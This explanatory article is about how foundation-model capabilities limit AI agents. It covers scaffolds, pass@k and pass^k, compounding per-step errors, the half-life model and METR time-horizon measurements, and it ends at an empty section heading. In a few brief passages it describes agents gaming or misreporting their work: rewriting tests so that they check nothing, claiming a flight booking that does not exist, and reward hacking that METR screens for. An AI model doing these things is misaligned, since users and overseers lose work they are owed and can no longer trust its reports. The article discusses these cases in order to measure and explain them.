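# How the capabilities of foundation models limit what AI agents can reliably do

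## What does an AI agent depend on in the model underneath it?

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and used as the base for many products. Most foundation models used in agents are language models that can also take in images. An AI agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. This repeats until the model stops choosing actions or the program reaches a limit. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these tools, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Agents are used to write software, answer customers, gather research from the web, and operate desktop programs by clicking and typing.

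By itself, a language model turns text and images into more text. To open a file or cancel a flight, it needs other software that reads its output, recognises a request for an action, and performs it. Developers call this software the scaffold, or sometimes the harness. It includes the prompts, the tools, any memory, and any retries and checks the developer has added. An agent's results therefore depend on both the model and the scaffold. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats any test of "an agent" as a test of the two working together.

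How much a system depends on its model varies with the system's design. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps and the model only carries them out, from agents, in which the model also chooses the sequence. Agents suit jobs whose steps nobody can list beforehand, but one poor choice by the model can send the whole job in the wrong direction.

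### A small task from start to finish

Anthropic's documentation for its agent-building software illustrates the loop with a short task in a software project. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file contains authentication code, and each test is a small program that runs part of that code and reports whether it behaved correctly.

The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the next steps in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are numbers that stand for pieces of text. The model generates new tokens, and software converts them back into text. The output is either a final reply to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the scaffold to do something.

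In the authentication example, the model's first output is a tool call to run the tests. Choosing this call takes a little reasoning, because the user has not said which tests fail or why, and running them is the quickest way to find out. The scaffold runs the command and adds the results, which show three failures, to the prompt.

Next the model reads two files, the authentication code and its tests. It then has to connect the error messages to particular lines and diagnose the problem. Most of the job's reasoning and planning happens here, though the planning may not appear as a separate step. Codex gives its model a tool for recording a plan, but a model can also go straight to the next tool call. If the diagnosis is wrong, everything the model does afterwards may be competent work on the wrong problem.

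The third turn depends on code generation. The model writes replacement lines, which must be valid code, fit the rest of the file, and be in the format the editing tool accepts. It then requests another test run, and all three tests pass.

The last output is a plain-text message to the user that the bug is fixed and the tests pass. It contains no tool call, so the loop ends. The loop itself does not verify that the job is complete, and relies on the model's judgment that it is. Anthropic makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent, whose final message may announce a booking when the airline's database holds no reservation. Developers can also set other stopping points, such as a cap on spending or on the number of turns, and a cap of two turns would have ended this job before the edit.

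Many jobs require the model to understand images, though no step in the example did. If the complaint had been that a login button covers the password field, the code might run and pass every test while the page stayed broken. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* lists taking a screenshot, along with running the tests and the build, as a way for a coding agent to check its work, and calls a way to see the result crucial for user interfaces. Agents that operate a computer through its screen need image understanding at nearly every turn, because the model must work out from a screenshot which window is open, what the last click did, and where to click next.

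An agent also depends on the model to find what matters in a record that grows with the length of the job. Each time Codex calls the model, it sends the user's request and every tool call and result so far. Each model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens that it can handle in one call, and Bolin notes that an agent making hundreds of tool calls can exhaust it. Scaffolds deal with this by replacing older material with a summary, so the model sometimes has to work from a shortened record that may omit an instruction the user gave early on.

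A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the request until the agent stops. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can differ because the model selects its tokens partly by chance. The agent might open the right file first in one run and follow a misleading error message for twenty turns in another.

### How tightly the model bounds the agent

The model made every choice in the authentication job: what to look at, what to blame, what to write, and when to stop. When the model makes a bad decision, the result is bad even if the scaffold carries it out correctly. The quality of the model's decisions therefore limits what the agent can do.

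The model's abilities only loosely limit the agent's, because tools supply what the model lacks. A model that cannot tell whether a program works by reading it can run it and look at the output. *Building effective agents* calls such results "ground truth" from the environment and describes them as crucial at each step. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the more quantitative a check is, the more easily the model can use it to verify its own work.

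Changing a tool can prevent a mistake that the model keeps making. While building a coding agent, Anthropic's engineers found that the model made errors with relative file paths, which give a file's location starting from the current folder, after the agent had moved to a different folder. Without changing the model, they made the tool accept only absolute paths, which work from any folder, and they report that the model then used the tool flawlessly.

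That is one developer's account of one tool, without figures, but there is similar evidence in the wider literature. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, reports a recurring finding that the scaffold often limits the length of task an agent can finish, and that the same model completes longer tasks in a better scaffold. It also lists the division of credit between model and scaffold among the field's open measurement problems. An agent's success rate therefore should not be read as a property of its model alone. Still, a scaffold cannot make up for every weakness in the model. A check can accept a correct answer only if the model produces one at least occasionally, and a test result helps only if the model interprets it properly.

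### Being able, being dependable, being willing

From here on, capability means what an agent can do in at least some runs under good conditions. Reliability means how consistently it behaves across runs and under small changes, and whether its failures are foreseeable and limited in harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats these properties as independent of raw capability, so a weaker system can be more dependable within its range than a highly capable one. For example, one agent might only correct spelling in code comments and never damage anything, while another sometimes repairs a bug that a whole team could not fix and sometimes breaks the build. The second agent is more capable, but most people would rather leave the first running overnight.

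An agent also depends on the model's willingness to behave as asked, which is separate from its ability to do so. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. For example, an agent could make the authentication tests pass by repairing the code or by rewriting the tests so that they check nothing. An agent that rewrites the tests may still be fully able to repair the code. A model may also refuse a request altogether, and Anthropic's software records refusal as a separate reason for stopping from finishing normally or running out of space for output.

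An agent can fail a task because it lacks the skill, has an unlucky run, or does something other than what the user wanted. In a table of results, all three can appear as the same failed run. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. A failed run shows that performance was missing, but not why. The remedy depends on the cause. Another attempt may succeed after bad luck, but it does little for a missing skill, and a tendency to tamper with tests calls for restrictions on what the agent may edit.

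### Counting success over several runs

Evaluators usually summarize an agent's performance by its average success rate over a set of tasks. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports most of its own results this way and finds the figure useful, but cautions that in isolation it can "flatten important nuances". One such nuance is the difference between capability and reliability. Two other measures show this difference, and both require running each task more than once.

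Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Researchers use it for work such as code generation, where automatic tests can pick out a good attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced the stricter pass^k, which is the chance that all k runs succeed. This stricter measure suits customer service because a customer whose refund went wrong isn't helped if another attempt would have gone right. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time gets three runs in a row right only about 42% of the time.

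If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

The score for a set of tasks is the average of the individual task scores. When k is 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays the same, while pass^k falls or stays the same.

Suppose two agents repeatedly attempt the same ten tasks. Agent A always solves six of them and never solves the other four. Agent B solves each task 60% of the time.

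| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success per run | 100% on six tasks, 0% on four | 60% on every task |
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 8% |

Repeating a task doesn't change A's result, so all its figures are 60%. B's chance of failing a task five times in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so its chance of succeeding at least once is about 99%. Its chance of succeeding all five times is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

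Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that one must compute the measure for each task and then average the results. Putting A's overall 60% into the formula would give a pass^5 of 8%, when the true figure is 60%. A and B are the two extremes for agents that average 60%. Any such agent has a pass^5 between 8% and 60% and a pass@5 between 60% and 99%, depending on how its successes are spread over the tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, interpret a pass^k far below pass@k as a sign that success depends heavily on chance.

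A manager who knows agent A's record can give it the six tasks it always solves and give the other four to a person, and nobody has to check A's output for mistakes. The manager can't divide the work this way with agent B, because it fails about four tasks in ten but a different four each time. A person has to check all ten to catch the failures. Rabanser and colleagues point out more generally that accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

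B can still be the better agent for some purposes. Suppose that an automatic check reliably recognises a correct result and that a failed attempt does no damage. The scaffold can then rerun B until the check passes, and after five attempts only about one task in a hundred remains unsolved. A would still fail the same four tasks. If there is no such check, or if a failed attempt could delete a customer's records, A is the better agent.

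Testers don't know a real agent's probability of success, so they estimate it from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in six out of ten runs on one task. Those ten runs form 45 pairs. Both runs succeeded in 15 of the pairs, which gives an estimated pass^2 of 33%. At least one run succeeded in 39 of them, which gives an estimated pass@2 of 87%. Yao and colleagues use this kind of counting for any k. Squaring the 60% success rate would give 36% for pass^2, but Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average.

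They also warn that a task with no observed successes may still have a success probability above zero. An agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail five runs in a row 59% of the time, and after those five runs, testers can't distinguish it from an agent that can never solve the task. They therefore need many runs to support the word "never" in the description of Agent A. Managers also rarely assign the exact tasks that testers ran, so they can use A's record to divide new work only if someone can tell, before the agent starts, whether a job resembles the six tasks or the four.

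## Why do small error rates matter so much in long tasks?

Agent B's 60% success rate was for whole runs, each made up of many steps, such as opening a file, reading an error message, and choosing which line to change. An agent can be very good at each of these steps and still fail most long jobs, because every added step is another chance to make a mistake.

The simplest way to calculate this is to assume that a task has n steps, that every step must succeed, and that each succeeds with probability p whatever happened before it. The chance that the first two steps both succeed is p × p, the chance for three is p³, and so on, which gives

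chance of completing the task = pⁿ.

If a single error fails the task and errors are independent, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. To complete such tasks 90% of the time, it needs a per-step accuracy of about 99.9% (0.9 to the power 1/100).

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0% |
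| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes can take about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. If it completes each step with probability p, its chance of completing the whole task falls to s after ln s / ln p steps. At 99% per step, the agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.5%, 138 steps. That half-point gain would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the agent can manage. Sinha and colleagues made this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), whose title refers to the mistaken impression that progress has slowed when only single-step scores have flattened.

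### The half-life model

One agent may do in a single command what another does in ten, so researchers often measure a task's length by how long a skilled human needs to complete it, rather than by the number of steps. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. Based on time horizons measured by the research organisation METR, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need to do the task.

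His model is the pⁿ formula with very small steps. Divide a task of length t into n equal pieces, and suppose the agent fails each piece with probability λt/n, where λ is the failure rate. It completes the task with probability (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λt) as the pieces shrink. Radioactive decay follows the same curve, so the agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Call this length T₅₀. The horizon for any other success rate s is then

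Tₛ = T₅₀ × ln(1/s) / ln 2.

The horizon for 80% success is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the horizon for 90% is 0.15 times, and the horizon for 99% is about 1/69. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours, a 90% horizon of about an hour and a half, and a 99% horizon of less than nine minutes. If the model is right, an agent's 50% horizon is much longer than the jobs anyone could hand it without checking the result.

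Researchers have not settled whether the model is right in general. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks. The model makes strong assumptions, and researchers have measured how most of them fail.

### Steps are not independent

The pⁿ formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If errors cluster in a few runs, the same average error rate causes fewer tasks to fail. Suppose an agent averages one error per hundred steps, but makes all its errors in one run out of ten, where it misreads the job and gets a tenth of its steps wrong. The other nine runs have no errors, so the agent completes about 90% of 100-step tasks, rather than the 37% expected if errors were independent.

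Errors do cluster, as an NVIDIA experiment illustrates. *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on long lists of small exercises. Depending on the list, the model had to add a few numbers, sort a few identifiers, look up words in a dictionary, or rearrange a table, and write out the result for every record. At the longest setting, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 55% of records right on average, yet 41 of its 240 documents were flawless. If each record had an independent 55% chance of being right, even one flawless document would be all but impossible, because a document can hold hundreds or thousands of records. DeepSeek's errors were concentrated in certain kinds of document. It got 96% of the arithmetic records right, but 26% of those in tables.

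The same experiment tests whether p stays constant as a task grows. If it did, the share of correct records would be the same in short and long documents. DeepSeek's share of correct records fell from 91% at about 4,000 tokens of combined input and output to 55% at about 128,000, and Qwen3.5 122B's fell from 88% to 44%. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy fell by 62.8% relative to its starting level. For these models, longer tasks had both more steps and a higher error rate at each step.

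The layout of the input also affected accuracy. When Willette and colleagues removed the numbers that labelled each record, accuracy at the longest setting fell by about two-thirds in sorting and lookup, but by only 16% in arithmetic. Models often produced a correctly sorted list of the wrong identifiers, which suggests that they could still perform the operation but had lost track of their position in the input. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which matches unnumbered records by position, so one omission can make everything after it count as wrong, though a missing row could do the same to a real ledger. Making each record harder, for example by giving it more numbers to add, lowered accuracy by 39.9% across the models.

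These figures come from models that had no tools and had reasoning switched off, so they answered without first working through the problem. An agent with a code interpreter could sort the identifiers with a short program, and its error rate would hardly depend on the length of the list. The experiment is better evidence that p varies with length, layout and difficulty than of how often any current agent would fail at such a task.

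### Some errors do no harm, and some spread

An agent can get a step wrong and still complete the task. It might run a command with a misspelled option, read the error message, and try again. If it errs on 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten errors before they do damage, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of completing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. Some errors need no repair, such as opening an irrelevant file, which only wastes a little time. If only 20 of the 100 steps can ruin the result, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 82% of the time, even without repairing anything.

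The p in the formula is therefore the chance that a step leaves behind no error that will ruin the result, not the share of steps that look correct to an observer. Testing steps in isolation cannot measure this chance. If an agent can see and undo its mistakes, putting its single-step score into the formula will usually underestimate its reliability.

An unrepaired error can also make later steps worse. This matters in real work, where an agent might recover from one slip but not from ten, though not under the strict formula, where the first error already loses the task. Sinha and colleagues tested for this effect in 2025 with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, and at every turn the model had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. Models that were almost perfect on the first turn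 became less accurate on later turns.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier mistakes contributed to its later ones by varying the proportion of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more errors the model made next. Larger models showed this effect too, but the models of that year that reasoned at length before answering did not. The result is therefore now mainly of historical interest for agents that use reasoning.

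Reasoning does not help much, however, when an earlier mistake has changed the files or data the agent is using. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a database agent that built an intermediate table and forgot to exclude deleted records. Every later analysis used that table, so the results were too high even though each later step might have been done properly. In another example, a shopping agent set a filter for new products but, after many pages, put a renewed one in the basket, even though the instruction was still in its context window.

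Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs by agents built on GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models, and used a language model to sort the failures into seven categories. They attribute 72.5% of failures to problems that arise during a run, including bad plans, misread instructions, unnoticed changes in the environment, and accumulated errors. The remaining 27.5% came from memory limits, forgotten constraints, and false assumptions. Bad plans were especially damaging because they often came early and prevented the agent from fixing mistakes it could otherwise have fixed.

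The categories are somewhat rough. When two experts labelled the same 40 failed runs, their agreement was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model's agreement with one human annotator was 0.84. Labels assigned after a failure also cannot show that the early error caused it. Sinha and colleagues have stronger evidence of cause because they inserted the errors themselves, but only for a much simpler task.

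### How success falls as tasks get longer

If every step is equally likely to fail, then as tasks get longer, the success rate falls fastest at first, because each added step removes the same fraction of what is left. Wang and colleagues found a different pattern when they lengthened tasks by adding subtasks and ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet three times at each length. Success rates held steady or fell gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The two models ended with similarly low scores in three of the four domains.

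Performance dropped after very few additions to website tasks, and after more additions to operating-system and database tasks. With simulated robots, it dropped almost immediately. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that reliably moves one coloured cube but fails completely when the task needs three moves in sequence.

One would expect this plateau and sharp drop if agents can tolerate a few errors but not many. The pattern could also come partly from how the tasks were lengthened, because each added subtask required one or two extra actions in some domains and more in others. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well handle longer tasks before their performance drops.

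Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran a larger experiment with a wider range of task lengths in *Beyond pass@1*. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with equal numbers in four bands of estimated human working time. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs. The table gives averages for the simpler scaffold. The last three columns show partial credit, where 1 means the agent completed every subtask.

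| Human time | Success per run | Software | Web research | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 60% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 51% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 120 minutes or more | 52% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Every model did worse on the longest tasks than on the shortest, but the decline was much smaller than a constant failure rate per human minute would produce. DeepSeek V3 succeeded in 93% of runs on tasks of up to five minutes and in 80% on the longest tasks. The longest tasks take at least 24 times as long, so the half-life model would predict a success rate of no more than 0.929²⁴, or 17%, on them.

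One reason is that the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many steps an agent needs. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. This fits the table, where software scores halve and document scores barely change. Another reason is that an average over many tasks mixes easy ones with hard ones. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99.9% of steps in half of its tasks and 97% in the other half. It would complete 86% of 10-step tasks, and someone who assumed a single failure rate would expect it to complete 23% of 100-step tasks. It would actually complete 48%, nearly all of them from the easier half.

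Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than pⁿ because an agent that has made one error tends to persist in it. Their data only partly support this. They treat the 30-to-120-minute tasks as four times as long as the shortest ones, so they predict each model's score by raising its short-task score to the fourth power. This predicts 33% for Qwen3 30B, which scored 22%. But eight of the ten models did better than predicted, including Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, which scored 63% against a prediction of 30%. On the 5-to-30-minute tasks, which they treat as twice as long as the shortest, roughly half the models scored below the prediction.

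As tasks got longer, the share of runs that ended before completing even the first subtask also rose, from 1% to 25% for GLM-4.5 Air. Persistent errors could explain this, but so could longer tasks starting with harder subtasks.

Their evidence that short tasks are a poor guide to long ones is more convincing. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B succeeded in 75% and 76% of runs on the shortest tasks, but in 55% and 34% on the longest. If a model's short-task score determined its failure rate, the two would have stayed about level. GLM-4.5 Air fell from 95% to 67%, and from first place to fourth. Its initial lead was within the margin of error, but its success rate fell much more than those of the other three leading models.

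Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect "meltdowns", the points at which an agent stops making coherent progress. They found most of them in two of the best models. DeepSeek V3 melted down in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks. They attribute this to ambitious strategies that spiral out of control, but the result may come from how they measured meltdowns. They flagged agents whose recent tool calls were unusually varied, with a threshold of about four different tools in five calls. This measure would flag an agent that searches, reads, edits and tests in quick succession, and would miss one stuck repeating the same call.

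### Errors on easy questions

Single steps in an agent's work are often easy, so it matters whether the best models still make mistakes on easy things. Google DeepMind tested this with a benchmark released on 24 November 2026. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) put 544 elementary questions to 18 models. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The models answer without tools or a scaffold, so that the results reflect the model alone.

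The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4, a stricter measure that gives a model credit for a family of question variants only if it answers every variant correctly in every repeated run. The best score was 92.4%, which *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Even that model made at least one error in about one family in thirteen.

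The errors rarely came from a lack of ability. All five leaders scored 100% on the lenient version of the measure, which requires only one success. Kelly and colleagues also report that 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 98.5% and 100% on the lenient measure, but between 18.6% and 92.4% on the strict one.

The error rate on easy questions in general should be lower than the single-try score of 97% implies, because each family of test questions was built from a seed question that some model had got wrong. To leave out questions that every model already answered reliably, Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Putting 97% into the pⁿ formula gives an agent less than an even chance of completing 23 steps, but this should underestimate its chance when the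 steps are typical easy ones.

The errors were also concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the most common visual mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these mistakes than with errors involving text and symbols. Visual errors therefore matter much more for an agent that works from screenshots than for one that works with text files.

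## How long a task can current agents complete?

The best agents can now complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person about a working week, as Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Faisal's article covers a measurement published on 20 November 2026 by METR, the nonprofit whose time horizons Ord used for his half-life model. METR reduces results on timed tasks to a single number, which does not mean that an agent can do somebody's job for a week or complete every week-long task.

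### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR gives people and agents the same tasks. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from a few seconds to more than 20 hours. Each task has written instructions, for example to implement a function or train a classifier, and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail.

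According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it times are professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, who work as fast as they can. METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that a task typically has about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measured time and used an expert's estimate instead.

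METR next tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold that suits it, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. In the main test, the agent usually attempts each task six to eight times, with limits on tokens and time. Software and human reviewers then look for reward hacking, which means satisfying a scoring rule without doing the intended task, and METR corrects the scores of runs where they find it.

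The last step is to fit a logistic curve to each agent's results. This is an S-shaped curve that goes from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. Alexander Barry sets out the formula in a March 2026 note for METR. If p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Fitting finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the right side is zero, the odds are even, and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds.

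The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so (h/t) to the power β must equal 4, which gives

T₈₀ = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

With a β of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. With a β of 0.6, it is a tenth.

The 80% horizon is read from the fitted curve rather than measured separately. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) points out that if an agent gets better at tasks it solves only a fifth of the time, the curve becomes flatter, and the agent's 80% horizon can fall even though it has not become worse at anything.

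### What a 50% horizon does not mean

A time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they look up less and often write code in one go.

A long task must also be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems would count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. The long lists of small exercises in the NVIDIA experiment would not count as long tasks either. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand.

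A 50% horizon of two hours could mean that the agent solves the same half of two-hour tasks every time, or that it has an even chance on each of them. METR's data on GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, fall between the two. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on every task, six runs would have all succeeded or all failed on only about 3% of tasks.

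GPT-5 thus behaved like Agent A on two-thirds of these tasks and like Agent B on the rest. If it solves the mixed tasks half the time, its average success is 50%, while its pass^5 is about 34% and its pass@5 about 66%, neither of which can be calculated from the horizon alone.

The difference between capability and reliability is even larger on longer tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) looks at 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite that METR estimates would take a person more than eight hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

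### The latest figures

METR's estimates and the uncertainty around them have both grown quickly. The table shows 50% horizons from METR's original March 2025 suite and from Time Horizon 1.1.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval for 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5 min | 4 min | 2 to 7 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
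| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 12 h | 5 h 18 min to 66 h |

The first five rows are the figures METR published in January 2026, and the last is the March figure Cotra gives. Between the two dates, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by up to about a fifth.

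GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between the two suites, although the model had not changed. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and had also switched testing software. The software made little difference, since o3 got horizons of 116 and 119 minutes when METR ran it on the new suite with the old and the new software. Most of the change came from the tasks and from chance, so horizons measured on different suites are not directly comparable.

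The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because few tasks in the suite were hard enough for it. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none longer than 30 hours. METR had human completion times for five of the 31 and estimated the rest. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

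METR tried to address this in its November 2026 update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original, as well as open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results on the open-ended tasks.

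Faisal, citing the news outlet The Information, writes that according to the update, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks about a working week long, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is faster than the long-run trend but in line with recent years. METR's original suite gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Time Horizon 1.1 gave 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

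The working week is a much rougher figure than the hours in the table. Faisal does not state the success rate it refers to, though METR's headline measure uses 50%. He also notes that most human times in the new suite are estimates. Barry compared earlier estimates with measured times and concluded that about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. For a task estimated at 40 hours, that range is 10 to 160 hours. Averaging over many tasks cancels much of this error unless the experts tend to err in the same direction.

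### Why the 80% horizon is so short

The half-life model assumes a constant failure rate, which implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, but METR's figures give smaller ratios. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of LessWrong posts, relayed METR's figures for GPT-5 and o3 when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 below is calculated from the adjustments in Barry's note.

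| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | | | 0.32 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

One likely reason is again that tasks of the same human length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate on every task, but has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its average success rate falls to 80% for tasks of about 40 minutes and to 50% for tasks of about three hours, and the ratio of those lengths is 0.22. The average drops quickly at first because the agent fails many of the hard tasks, then more slowly because it still completes most of the easy ones.

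Nguyen and Fithian found strong evidence in METR's data that something other than the time a task takes humans makes particular tasks easy or hard for particular agents. They looked at every set of repeated runs by one model on one task. In 83% of the sets, all the runs had the same outcome. If human time determined an agent's chance of success and the runs were otherwise independent, the share would have been about 60%.

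The low ratios therefore don't refute the half-life model for tasks of a single kind. They also suggest that sorting tasks by kind can let people delegate much longer ones. In the example above, someone who could recognise the easier kind in advance could delegate tasks of that kind lasting up to about five hours, instead of 40 minutes, at the same 80% success rate.

The very low ratio for Opus 4.6 is partly an artefact of fitting a logistic curve. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when an agent fails one, the whole curve has to be flatter to fit the failure. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made its record strictly better, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

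Barry also fitted all the models with one shared slope, so a few odd failures could not flatten a single agent's curve. This version predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any other he tried, and it gives Opus 4.6 a ratio of about 0.19. Errors in the human times also flatten the curves, because they put some hard tasks among the short ones and some easy tasks among the long ones. A ratio of about a fifth is probably a better guide for recent agents than a tenth. If the working week in the November figures is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be about eight hours.

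A user who wants to leave an agent unsupervised would care more about a 99% horizon, but METR does not publish one. It says an accurate figure would require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are harder to design and harder to get reliable human times for. One broken task in a hundred would hide the difference between an agent that succeeds 99% of the time and one that never fails.

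An estimate of the 99% horizon would also depend heavily on the choice of curve. Extending Opus 4.6's logistic curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, while assuming a constant failure rate with the same 50% horizon gives about ten minutes. Data on success rates near 50% can't establish which curve is right. METR expects the true 99% horizon to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates, but a similar growth rate doesn't determine its current length.

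### Disputes over the estimates

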